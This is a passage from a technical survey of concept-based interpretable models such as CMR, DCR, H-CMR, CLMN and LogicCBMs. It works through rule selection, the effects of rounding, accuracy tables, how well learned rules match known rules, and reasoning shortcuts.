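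The term applies only when ŷ is 1, because describing the concepts and predicting the right label go together for positive examples but conflict for negative ones. For instance, an apple that is hard, round and not yellow is a negative example for the label "banana". The rule that describes it best, "round and not soft and not yellow", is true for this apple and would label it a banana. Without the term, the selector can pick any rule that is false for the apple, such as "yellow and not round". Debot and colleagues list this as a limitation, because CMR's rules explain why something is a banana but do not describe what is typical of things that are not.

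With a weight of 0.5 for irrelevant concepts, the factors for "holds" and "does not hold" always add up to 1, so q is a proper probability. It is the probability of getting the observed concept values by reading them off the rule and tossing a fair coin for each irrelevant concept. The weight also has to make "irrelevant" the right choice when a concept varies. Suppose one soft banana and one hard banana select the same rule. If "soft" is irrelevant, the term gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the two together. If the decoder instead gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 0.5 each, the result is the same. With a weight below 0.5, this undecided mixture would score higher than "irrelevant", and rounding it would produce a literal that is false for one of the two bananas. A weight close to 1 would hardly reward a matching role over an irrelevant one.

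At exactly 0.5, the prototype term is the same for "irrelevant" and the mixture, so the choice between them depends on the original label term. With "irrelevant", the rule is true for both bananas and the label term is 1 × 1 = 1, while with the mixture it is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Debot and colleagues plotted the optimum for each case, with the following results.

| Positive examples that select the rule | Best role, label term only | Best role, prototype term only | Best role, both terms |
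|---|---|---|---|
| All have the concept | positive, irrelevant or any mixture of the two | positive | positive |
| None has the concept | negative, irrelevant or any mixture of the two | negative | negative |
| One has it and one does not | irrelevant | any role probabilities with positive and negative equal | irrelevant |

Only the two terms together give the intended role in every row.

The prototype term makes rules longer. On MNIST-Addition, one of CMR's rules for the sum 3 requires the first digit to be 2 and the second to be 1, and negates the other 18 concepts. The rule therefore has 20 literals, compared with two in DCR's rules for the same task.

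### Balancing the two terms

Debot and colleagues balance the two terms with a weight β, an exponent on the label term:

log Σⱼ p(j | x) · p(ŷ | ĉ, j)^β · q(ĉ | j)^ŷ.

For a negative example, the exponent ŷ is 0, so the prototype term is 1 and has no effect. If β is too small, the prototype term dominates, and CMR may learn rules that are useful only for predicting 1.

With a large β, a few exceptions are enough to remove a concept from a rule. Suppose the selector chooses a rule only for positive examples, each time with probability 1, and most of these examples have a given concept. Maximising the objective and rounding the result makes the concept positive in the rule only if the examples with the concept outnumber those without it by more than 3(1 + β) to 1. Otherwise the concept becomes irrelevant. The ratio is 3.3 to 1 for β = 0.1 and 93 to 1 for β = 30.

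This is useful when the encoder often gets a concept wrong, because its mistakes look like exceptions. Debot and colleagues recommend a larger β then. They used 30 on CelebA, where CMR predicted about 87% of concept values correctly, and 0.1 on MNIST-Addition, where it predicted 99.7% correctly. They chose β, the number of rules and the size of the rule embeddings partly by looking at the learned rules, so the rulebooks they print are not what CMR would produce if tuned for accuracy alone.

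### Resetting the selector

The selector and the rulebook are trained together, and the training signal for a rule's embedding is proportional to the probability that the selector gives that rule. If the selector gives a rule almost no probability early in training, the rule's embedding hardly changes, so the rule doesn't become useful and its probability stays low.

To get out of such dead ends, Debot and colleagues repeatedly reset the selector to new random weights during training, but keep the learned rule embeddings and decoder. The new selector may then select rules that the old one did not. How often they reset the selector depends on the dataset.

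| Dataset | Labels | Concepts | Maximum rules per label | β | Passes through the data between resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 19 | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 |
| C-MNIST | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| CelebA | 3 | up to 37 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| CEBaB | 2 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| CUB | 10 | 112 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

On CEBaB, training ran for 300 passes, so the selector started again about 30 times.

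### From role probabilities to one rule

After training, CMR gives each concept its most likely role, so each embedding stands for exactly one rule. The rulebook is then a list of roles, and the decoder and embeddings are no longer needed.

Rounding can change the model's predictions. The "apple" rule was true with probability 0.648 for the red object, but after rounding it is true. If a concept's role probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, rounding would choose a single role despite the nearly even split. Debot and colleagues report that the probabilities are typically close to 0 or 1 by the end of training, in which case rounding changes little.

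### A prediction in numbers

For a new input, the concept values are uncertain too. The probability of the label is

p(y = 1 | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) · Πᵢ tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the probability that concept i satisfies its role in the j-th rule. It is the concept's probability if the role is positive, 1 minus that probability if the role is negative, and 1 if the role is irrelevant.

Suppose that the encoder predicts 0.9 for "red", 0.2 for "square" and 0.1 for "on a table". The rulebook for "apple" contains two rules.

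| | Red and not square | Red and on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Red (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square (0.2) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 |
| On a table (0.1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the rule is true | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Selector probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution | 0.576 | 0.018 |

The label probability is 0.576 + 0.018 = 0.594, so the model predicts "apple".

The multiplication is the same as in product fuzzy logic. But an irrelevant concept contributes a factor of exactly 1, so it cannot lower the score the way a concept with low relevance can in DCR.

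In their experiments, Debot and colleagues rounded the concept values to prevent leakage. "Red" then becomes 1 and the other two become 0. The first rule is true and the second is false, so the label probability is 0.8. With rounded concepts, the label probability is always the total selector probability of the rules that are true.

Because CMR sums over all the rules, weighted by their selector probabilities, the label can differ from the result of the most probable rule. Suppose three rules have selector probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and only the first is false. The label probability is 0.55, so the model predicts 1 although the most probable rule gives 0. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes CMR as running only the selected rule, but its formula also sums over all the rules. The two descriptions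 agree when the selector gives nearly all its probability to one rule.

### What changes when the set of rules is finite

With 12 concepts, there are 531,441 possible conjunctions, and a reader cannot know in advance which of them DCR will write. A CMR with five rules per label can use only those five for each label. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) generalises CMR to other kinds of formulas and keeps the set finite so that a person can inspect and validate all of it.

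A finite rulebook also gives an exact formula for the whole label predictor. For two rules it is

y ⇔ (the selector picks rule 1 ∧ rule 1 is true) ∨ (the selector picks rule 2 ∧ rule 2 is true),

where the selector picks exactly one. Unlike DCR's formula for a class, this one also holds for inputs that the model has never seen. That makes it possible to check properties of the rules before deployment and to add rules by hand.

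The formula has to include the selector's choice, because a stored rule need not be correct for every input. Debot and colleagues showed this by allowing only nine rules per sum on MNIST-Addition. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so at least one rule has to cover more than one pair. One learned rule for the sum 9 makes the digits 1 and 8 irrelevant on both images and negates all the others. It is correctly true for (1, 8) and (8, 1), but it is also true for (1, 1) and (8, 8). The model gets the last two pairs right only if the selector doesn't choose this rule for them.

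The number of rules affects how much CMR's prediction depends on the selector. Debot and Marra point out that more rules let the label predictor express more complex relationships between the concepts and the label. They treat the choice of rule as a side-channel that a person cannot interpret. A model whose rules are not expressive enough has to rely more on this side-channel, even when the concepts are sufficient to predict the label. In principle, three rules are enough for CMR to match any neural network's accuracy, but only because the selector can then decide the label by itself.

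More rules also take longer to read. With 20 rules for each of 19 sums, the rulebook for adding two digits contains up to 380 rules, each of which assigns a role to every one of the 20 concepts.

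## Can the method handle chains of concepts, text and formulas other than conjunctions?

CMR makes the last step of a prediction readable, but a neural network still predicts every concept. If it predicts "danger in front", nobody can see why. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Hierarchical CMR (H-CMR), which uses rules for the concepts as well. It can predict "danger in front" from "pedestrian present" with one rule, and "press the brakes" from "danger in front" with another. Other researchers have applied rule generation to text or replaced the conjunctions with equations.

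### A rule memory for every concept

H-CMR treats labels as concepts and stores several rules for each concept. As in CMR, a decoder turns each learned rule embedding into a role for each concept (positive, negative or irrelevant). A concept is a parent of another if it appears in at least one of the other's rules, so the rules together define a graph with arrows from parents to children.

A concept whose rules are all empty has no parents. Debot and colleagues call it a source concept, and an encoder network predicts it directly from the input. The encoder also returns a vector with more information about the input.

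For every other concept, a selector receives this vector and the values of the parents, and gives each of the concept's rules a probability. The concept's own probability is the total probability of the rules that are true. A parent can therefore affect its child both through the choice of rule and through the rule's result. (The printed formula for running a rule leaves out the irrelevant role, but the examples and proofs only work if irrelevant concepts have no effect.)

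Rules like these could be circular. If "dock" depends on "port" and "port" depends on "dock", the model can't compute either of them first. H-CMR prevents this by learning a numerical priority for each concept. A concept can appear only in rules for concepts with a lower priority, and the model fixes its role as irrelevant in all other rules. Every arrow then leads from a higher priority to a lower one, so no chain of arrows can return to its starting point. (One sentence in the paper reverses this order, but the equations use the order given here.) The concept with the highest priority can't have parents, so there is always at least one source.

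A comparison of two priorities is either true or false, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Debot and colleagues therefore use straight-through estimation, which keeps the true-or-false comparison when computing the prediction but treats it as smooth when computing gradients. They use the same method for the roles, which H-CMR draws at random during training.

During training, the model computes each concept from the annotated values of its parents, so it doesn't have to work through the graph in order. However, the rules are therefore never trained on wrongly predicted parents. The number of roles grows with the number of rules per concept and the square of the number of concepts, reaching about 63,000 for the 112 concepts of CUB with five rules each.

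### A prediction in two steps

Suppose a driving model has learned priorities of 4 for "pedestrian present", 3 for "green light", 2 for "danger in front" and 1 for the label "brake". The two concepts with the highest priorities are sources, and the encoder gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. H-CMR rounds both to 1, runs the rules for "danger in front", rounds the result, and then runs the rules for "brake".

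| Predicted | Stored rule | Rule value | Selector probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in front | pedestrian present | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Danger in front | pedestrian present ∧ ¬green light | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Brake | danger in front | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brake | ¬green light | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

"Danger in front" has a probability of 0.7, which rounds to 1, so "brake" gets a probability of 0.8.

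Rounding discards the 0.3 probability that there is no danger. In that case both rules for "brake" would be false, because the light is green. Even if we take the pedestrian and the light as certain, the exact probability of "brake" is therefore only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An exact calculation must cover every combination of parent values, and the number of combinations doubles with each parent. Debot and colleagues round to avoid this computation and to prevent leakage. But in a long chain, the model discards some uncertainty at every step.

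The explanation for the driver is that the car brakes because there is danger in front, and there is danger because a pedestrian is present. It doesn't cover why the selector chose "pedestrian present" over the rule that also mentions the light, even though that rule would have given the opposite answer. Each link in the chain adds another unexplained choice like this.

If a concept has the two rules "parent holds" and "parent does not hold", exactly one of them is true for any input, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. Debot and colleagues use this to prove that H-CMR can match any neural classifier with only two rules per concept.

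### How accurate the chains are

Debot and colleagues compared concept accuracy on four image datasets. CUB and MNIST-Addition come with annotated concepts. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a language model proposed the concepts and a vision-language model annotated them. The fourth dataset is synthetic and deliberately difficult, with pairs of images of handwritten zeros and ones and seven concepts. Two concepts hold in a random 70% of cases where a given image shows a one. The other five are noisy XORs of other concepts.

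The comparison included an ordinary neural network that predicts all concepts directly, as CMR does. It also included Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, which model correlations between concepts, and Causal Concept Graph Models, which learn a graph but use neural networks to compute along it. Over three runs on these datasets, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as the others, while also making the steps between concepts readable.

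Debot and colleagues also measured label accuracy on MNIST-Addition with different numbers of concepts. H-CMR and the causal graph model stayed accurate with small concept sets, but the stochastic model and a standard bottleneck model with hard concepts did not. This fits the proof, since H-CMR's selectors can use information that the concepts lack.

The rules H-CMR learned on CIFAR10 include "hooves if long neck" and "engines if four wheels". They work because the dataset has only ten classes, and its long-necked animals with hooves are horses. Debot and colleagues stress that the graph only shows which concepts the model uses to predict which others, and that H-CMR is not meant to find causes in the world. As with CMR, people can edit the stored rules and check them with verification software.

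### Rules for text

Using DCR on text only requires replacing the image encoder with a language model. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues did this with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (2024). They prompted it to sum up each text in one word and used its internal vector at that point to represent the text. Their model computes concept embeddings from this vector, and DCR's role and relevance networks then write the rule, which alone determines the label.

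One variant of the method needs no human annotation. Mixtral suggests the concepts and judges whether each one applies to a text, and the remaining networks learn only from the label error. On a dataset about depression, with six suggested concepts such as hopelessness and fatigue, the rules were 97.2% accurate, the same as an ordinary neural classifier.

The Concept Language Model Network (*CLMN*; Yang, 2025) also adapts DCR's two networks to text, but unlike in DCR, the rule does not determine the label. CLMN computes a vector for the text and an embedding for each concept, joins them, and passes the result through an ordinary neural layer and a linear layer to produce the final label. The rule is a separate output that the model learns to match to the same label.

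The printed formula for the rule also differs from DCR's. For each class, CLMN computes

min over all concepts of max(1 − role, relevance).

DCR compares the role with the concept's truth value, but this formula contains no truth value, so the concept prediction can influence the result only through the embedding, from which the networks compute role and relevance. The formula also oddly lets an irrelevant concept limit the class score. A concept with a role of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 limits the score to 0.1, whereas DCR would practically ignore it. The formula may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the code.

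Yang tested CLMN on restaurant reviews from an extended version of CEBaB. For this version, ChatGPT suggested extra concepts, such as cleanliness, and labelled additional reviews. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Text encoder | Encoder without CLMN | CLMN, final label | CLMN, rule only | CLMN, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa | 71.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 87.5 |
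| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| LSTM | 47.5 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 75.7 |

Yang justifies the separate classifier by arguing that the rule layer alone would perform badly. The rule layer alone was less accurate with every encoder, but only by about 1 point with GPT-2 and 4 with BERT. The gap was 9 points with the LSTM, an older type of network.

The rule explains the rule layer's output. If that output agrees with the final label, the rule is a plausible justification for the label, but it didn't produce the label. Yang doesn't report how often the two agree. For BERT, based on the accuracies alone, they could disagree on anywhere from 4% to 65% of the reviews.

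Yang also trained the BERT version with and without the parts of the loss that cover the concepts and the rule.

| Loss covers, besides the final label | Concept accuracy | Rule accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 71.8 | 8.4 | 68.6 |
| Concepts | 87.3 | 19.6 | 69.6 |
| Rule | 26.5 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Concepts and rule | 85.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

The final accuracy barely changes even when the rule is almost always wrong, so the final classifier doesn't need the rule. The third row is more worrying because the rule was most accurate there, even though the model got only about a quarter of the concept values right. The embeddings evidently contain enough information about the label for the rule layer to work without meaningful concepts, so an accurate rule from CLMN is weak evidence that the named concepts mattered.

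### Weights instead of literals

De Santis and colleagues also built a version of their text model that writes a linear equation for each input. The score of a class is

ŷ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + b,

where c₁ to cₖ are the concept values. A neural network computes each weight from that concept's embedding. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and a weight near 0 means that the concept hardly matters for this text. Another network computes the bias b from all the embeddings together.

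The table compares the two versions, both trained on annotated concepts, with an ordinary neural network and a decision tree that takes only the concept values as input. The datasets are CEBaB, MultiEmotions-IT (Italian texts labelled with emotions) and drug reviews. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Neural network | Rule per input | Equation per input | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
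| CEBaB | 88.8 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 77.2 |
| MultiEmotions-IT | 75.7 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Drug reviews | 63.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 47.2 |

Both versions are far more accurate than the tree, but neither is consistently better than the other, so the choice depends mainly on which is more useful to a reader.

One advantage of weights is that they show whether a concept counts for or against a label. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a positive restaurant review that praises the food but complains about rushed service. The rule is "good food and not good service", and the model correctly predicts "positive". When the review also complains about noise, the rule becomes "good food and not good service and not good noise", and the model wrongly predicts "negative". Good food appears in the rules for both labels, so a reader can't tell from them that it counts in the restaurant's favour. The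 linear equation gives good food a weight of +1 in both cases, and the prediction stays positive.

Weights also let concepts compensate for each other. A single wrong concept can flip the result of a conjunction, but it can only shift a sum by its weight. Sums are much shorter for conditions that involve counting. "At least five of these ten symptoms" takes one equation with ten equal weights and a threshold, but 252 conjunctions, one for each set of five.

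However, equations are worse than logic rules at showing that the absence of a concept mattered. DCR can write "yellow and not round" for a banana. In a linear equation, the term for "round" is 0 if the fruit isn't round, whatever the weight. Any effect of not being round has to be included in the bias, where a reader can't identify it.

The bias can determine the whole prediction. For the XOR of two concepts, the bias network can take both embeddings as input and return 1 when exactly one concept holds, with both weights at 0. The equation then gives the right label but contains no explanation. De Santis and colleagues describe the bias as optional, but without it the score is always 0 when no concept is present.

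Equations whose weights change with the input can also form chains. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents in a causal graph, and a neural network sets the weights for each input. Each equation is linear, but the changing weights let the model approximate nonlinear relationships. The reader gets a list of influences and their strengths, whereas H-CMR would give a condition to check.

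### A limited set of equations

A network that generates weights can produce an unlimited number of equations. Like CMR, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* avoids this by using a selector and a finite set of stored equations, which De Santis and colleagues call experts. In the linear version, the experts' weights are fixed after training.

The symbolic version can learn other kinds of formulas, and users choose which mathematical operations it may contain. Training has three stages:

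1. The concept encoder and the selector learn together with several small neural networks, which stand in for the formulas. The selector learns to divide the data among them.
2. For each part of the data, an evolutionary search looks for a short formula that fits it. This is known as symbolic regression.
3. The formulas replace the small networks, and further training adjusts their constants along with the encoder and the selector.

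Someone who finds exponentials confusing can exclude them and repeat the search for formulas without retraining the encoder and selector from scratch. For classification, De Santis and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations are enough to express XOR, which is c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ when the concepts are 0 or 1. This one formula covers all four cases, so the selector doesn't need to choose between formulas.

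The models also handle regression, where the output is a number that a true-or-false rule can't express directly. De Santis and colleagues report that algebraic formulas beat Boolean rules by up to 65% when there are many concepts, and that suitable formulas can match the accuracy of black-box models.

They also prove that enough linear equations can approximate any continuous function, but the number required may be large. With n concepts and M equations that each cover an equal share of the concept space, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(2/n). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^(n/2) times as many equations, which is 32 times as many for 10 concepts and about 1,000 times as many for 20, too many for anyone to read. A small set works well only if the true relationship is close to linear or the prediction depends heavily on which equation the selector picks.

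### Fixed logic gates

If the main problem is that conjunctions are too limited, a richer fixed formula may make a selector unnecessary. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, combine pairs of concepts with logic gates such as "and", "implies" and XOR. For each pair, the model learns how much weight to give each of 16 possible gates and passes on the largest weighted result. A linear layer then turns these results into class scores. The weights and pairs are the same for every input, so no network writes or selects a rule. (The gate with the largest result can still vary. If "and" has weight 0.5 and "or" has 0.3, "and" wins when both concepts hold, and "or" wins when only one does.)

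This model was 81.1% accurate on CUB, compared with 75.2% for a standard bottleneck model with a linear predictor. Vemuri and colleagues also compared it with DCR on problems with known logic. For XOR, their model learned the single gate "c₁ XOR c₂" with 16 parameters, while DCR needed two conjunctions and 180 parameters. For the XOR of three concepts, their model used 48 parameters and DCR used 783. On synthetic images of cones, spheres and other shapes, with classes that follow logical formulas, their model made no errors, and DCR's error rates were between 0.4% and 1.7%. They trained each model only twice on these images.

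The concepts in these tests determine the label, which is the most favourable case for fixed logic. If the concept set were incomplete, generated and selected rules would have an advantage over fixed logic.

### Neural interpretable reasoning

Rules, equations and symbolic formulas can all fit the same scheme, which Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, call "neural generation and interpretable execution". A neural network generates the concept values c and the parameters w of a simple function, and the model then runs this function on the concepts:

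p(y | x) = ∫ Σ p(y | c, w) · p(c, w | x) dw,

where the sum runs over the concept values and the integral over the parameters. In DCR, w contains the roles and relevances. In CMR it is the selected rule, and in a linear model it is the weights. For instance, the network in a self-driving car might detect an ambulance and give it a weight of 2 in the decision to brake.

The paper has no experiments. Its main contribution is inference equivariance, a test for whether a system is interpretable. For example, someone who has lost the manual for their thermostat can translate the position of its wheel into "medium heat" and predict from this that they will be comfortable. They can also let the thermostat run and translate the number on its display into "comfortable". They understand the thermostat if both methods always give the same answer.

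Checking every case quickly becomes impossible because a system with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ states, which is over a billion for 30 variables. To reduce the work, Barbiero and colleagues check only the step from concepts to label and leave the concept encoder to a separate check. They also split a complicated function into many simple ones, only one of which applies at a time. Their example is a thermostat with 365 knobs and a light that shows which knob works that day.

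The light makes the thermostat easy to use today, but the owner can't predict which knob will work next week without knowing what controls the light. Similarly, in DCR and CMR, a neural network determines which rule applies to each input. Barbiero and colleagues informally call a system interpretable if its user can accurately forecast its outputs. By that standard, these models are interpretable once the user has seen the rule for an input, but not necessarily before.

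A later paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), gives exact conditions under which such a check can avoid exponential computation. There must be fewer concepts than input features, the concepts must translate soundly into terms the user understands, and they must form a "lossless" representation. An incomplete concept set seems to fail the last condition, since it leaves out information that the label depends on. If so, the check can't avoid exponential computation in the case where generating a rule for each input improves accuracy most.

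## Do the learned rules match known rules, and do their concepts keep their meaning?

For XOR, MNIST-Addition and C-MNIST, and partly for Trigonometry, people can compare the rules a model learns with the known rule that produces the labels. But a match is informative only if the concepts in the rule mean what their names suggest. A model that uses "first digit is 3" for pictures of fours could do correct arithmetic on the wrong digits. This risk is greatest when the training data has no concept labels, as in DCR's experiment on MNIST-Addition.

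### DCR on XOR and Trigonometry

Barbiero and colleagues print a selection of DCR's rules next to the rules they list as true. The two agree in every case.

| Dataset | Label | Rule | Rounded and soft rule disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ | 0.00% |
| XOR | 0 | c₁ ∧ c₂ | 0.00% |
| XOR | 1 | ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ | 0.02% |
| XOR | 1 | c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ | 0.01% |
| Trigonometry | 0 | ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ ∧ ¬c₃ | 0.00% |
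| Trigonometry | 1 | c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ | 0.00% |
| MNIST-Addition | 18 | first is 9 ∧ second is 9 | 0.00% |
| MNIST-Addition | 17 | first is 9 ∧ second is 8 | 0.00% |
| MNIST-Addition | 17 | first is 8 ∧ second is 9 | 0.00% |

The paper defines the percentages as how often DCR's rounded and soft rules give different labels, although it introduces them as error rates relative to the true rules. They therefore measure the effect of rounding, and a rule that was wrong for every input would score 0% if rounding never changed its label.

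On XOR, a correct label almost guarantees that DCR's rule matches the known one. DCR's rules there contain both concepts, and the only such conjunction that is true for a given input is the one that lists the input's own concept values. For example, if only c₁ holds, the rule is "c₁ and not c₂". The same applies to Trigonometry, where the rules contain all three concepts.

Trigonometry has a bigger problem, because the rules listed as true don't fit the paper's own definition of the dataset. The three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, are independent and normally distributed around 0, and the concepts are their signs. The seven features are sin(h) + h and cos(h) + h for each number, and the sum of the three squares. The label is 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 0, which leaves three cases:

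- If h₁ and h₂ are both positive, the label is 1, and the correct rule is c₁ ∧ c₂.
- If both are negative, the label is 0, and the correct rule is ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂.
- If their signs differ, the label depends on which number is further from 0, and no rule over the signs can determine it.

The listed rules add the third concept, h₃, in the first two cases. They are never wrong, because if all three numbers are positive, so are the first two. But they make h₃ look relevant, and they cover only a quarter of the inputs, while the shorter rules cover half. They would be the right rules if the label depended on the sum of all three numbers. However, in one of the paper's counterfactual examples, the first two numbers are positive and the third is negative, and DCR still correctly predicts 1.

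Barbiero and colleagues also use the rules to explain DCR's mistakes, and attribute the four they list from Trigonometry to wrongly predicted concepts. But in all four, the first concept is false and the second is true, and the signs don't determine the label in that case. DCR could have made these mistakes even if it had predicted every concept correctly.

They also list an XOR input for which both concepts are false and the label is 1, and conclude that the dataset contains a wrong label. This would be odd, because each label is by definition computed directly from the concepts. It seems more likely that one of the two numbers was just above 0.5 and the encoder wrongly put it below.

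### DCR on addition

MNIST-Addition is a better test, because DCR's rules there use only two of the 20 concepts. The published list covers 10,000 training examples and contains 101 different rules. A hundred of them are correct, one for each possible pair of digits, and DCR used each between 72 and 137 times. The only wrong rule is "first is 3 and second is 6" for the sum 8, which DCR used once. Perhaps the encoder misread a 5 as a 6 for the second digit, but the embeddings still led DCR to the correct sum.

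The list tests DCR's arithmetic but not how well it recognizes the digits. If the encoder mistakes the first digit, a 4, for a 9 and the second is a 5, DCR can write "first is 9 and second is 5" for the sum 14. This rule counts as correct, although the sum should be 9. DCR got 97.4% of the test sums right, and since its arithmetic is almost perfect, most of its mistakes are probably misread digits.

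### CMR on addition and coloured digits

Recovering the true rules is harder for CMR than for DCR, because each rule CMR stores has to work for many inputs. Debot and colleagues report that CMR found all the true rules on MNIST-Addition and C-MNIST in each of three runs. On C-MNIST, one of its rules for the label "even" requires the digit to be 0, negates the other nine digits and marks both colours as irrelevant. But CMR learned from annotated concepts, whereas DCR had to discover the digits in its addition experiment.

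With a larger rulebook, CMR might well have learned rules that mention colour. Each label covers five digits, and CMR could store at most six rules per label, so there was hardly any room for separate rules for red and green digits. With more room, the prototype term would favour separate rules. For a red 0, the rule "0 and red and not green" and the rule with both colours irrelevant both give the right label, but the first gets a prototype score of 1 and the second only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These scores ignore an extra weighting that Debot and colleagues used on this dataset.

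### Rules that people can only judge by inspection

Nobody knows the true rules for Mutagenicity or CEBaB, so researchers can only check whether the learned rules look plausible.

Many of DCR's rules for mutagenic molecules include phenols and dimethylamines, which are groups of atoms that can be highly toxic in combination. Barbiero and colleagues take this as a sign that DCR can find meaningful relationships. However, the rules on this dataset contain 13 to 14 of the 30 concepts on average, so a harmful group could easily appear in many of them by chance. Toxic groups also don't necessarily cause mutations. The evidence would be more convincing if the same groups rarely appeared in the rules for non-mutagenic molecules.

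The groups of atoms that serve as concepts on this dataset have no names either, so a person has to look at five sample fragments from each group and work out what they have in common. This is easier for some groups than for others. Barbiero and colleagues give two of the groups the same description, a star-shaped structure, and connect it with both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

For CEBaB, Debot and colleagues print two of CMR's rules:

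- A review is negative if the food, the ambience and the noise are all not good.
- A review is positive if the food and the ambience are not bad and the noise is unknown.

Both rules sound sensible, but each concept group also has the value "unknown", so both rules are true for a review that mentions none of these things. The label for such a review depends on which rules the selector picks, and a reader can't tell this from the rules.

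### How DCR learned digits without concept labels

In DCR's addition experiment, the encoder sorts each image into one of ten numbered concepts. Training doesn't determine which number goes with which digit, so concept 7 might be true for images of threes. Barbiero and colleagues therefore had to match the concept numbers to the digits by hand before they could print readable rules.

The concepts corresponded to digits because the Gumbel-softmax layer limited the encoder to one concept per image, and the second label predictor had to predict the sum from those concepts alone.

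If the encoder sorted threes and fours into the same concept, the second label predictor could not distinguish a 3 and a 2 from a 4 and a 2, although their sums are 5 and 6. To get every sum right, the encoder has to distinguish all ten digits, and since there are ten concepts per image, each digit gets its own. The concepts then lack only names, which a person can add by looking at a few images.

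This argument works for addition because changing one digit always changes the sum. If the task were to tell odd digits from even ones, the encoder could use one concept for all odd digits and another for all even ones, and the model could still predict every label correctly. DCR's success on addition therefore doesn't show that it would find meaningful concepts on other tasks without concept labels.

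### Reasoning shortcuts

A model takes a reasoning shortcut if it predicts the correct labels from wrongly assigned concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues review the research on this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026). Most of this research concerns models that receive a fixed rule, such as "add the two digits", and have to learn the concepts from the labels alone.

In one example, the training data has only two pairs of digit images: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The model can read the images in different ways and still get both sums right.

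| Image shows | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum for 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Sum for 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The training labels can't reveal the mistake. But if the model is later given a 2 and a 4, the shortcut gives 4 + 3 = 7 instead of 6. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different readings fit the training data, and only one is intended.

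In this example, more data would solve the problem. A pair of twos sums to 4, so a model that reads both images the same way must read each as a 2.

For some rules, however, even complete data isn't enough. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A model that confuses the two makes the right decision in every possible situation, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

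### When shortcuts can be ruled out

To find out whether a task allows shortcuts, researchers can count the ways of replacing the true concept values with others without changing any training label. Leaving all the values as they are is always one of them. If there is no other, a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues from 2025 guarantees that a model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, this requires several conditions:

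- The input determines the true concept values, and these determine the label.
- The model receives the correct rule in advance.
- The model becomes less certain of its label if it divides its probability between concept values that lead to different labels. Probabilistic models generally meet this condition.
- The model fits the full distribution of the data, as if it had unlimited training examples.

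The number of shortcuts depends on both the rule and the encoder. With XOR, two combinations of concept values give the label 0 and two give the label 1. If the encoder sees both inputs together, it can map each combination to either of the two with the same label. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the encoder processes each input separately and in the same way, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

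Digit addition has no shortcuts if the encoder processes each image separately and in the same way, and the training data includes all pairs. Two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so the encoder must classify each of them as d. But an encoder that processes both images together could replace any pair with another that has the same sum. Ten pairs have the sum 9, and each could be mapped to any of the ten, which gives 10¹⁰ possible mappings. If the encoder is unrestricted, shortcuts are ruled out only when each label belongs to exactly one combination of concept values. In digit addition, only the sums 0 and 18 meet this condition.

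Takemura and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2026. If swapping two concept values turns one valid assignment into another, the labels can't determine the concepts. XOR fails this check because 0 and 1 can be swapped. But Marconato and colleagues note that passing it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

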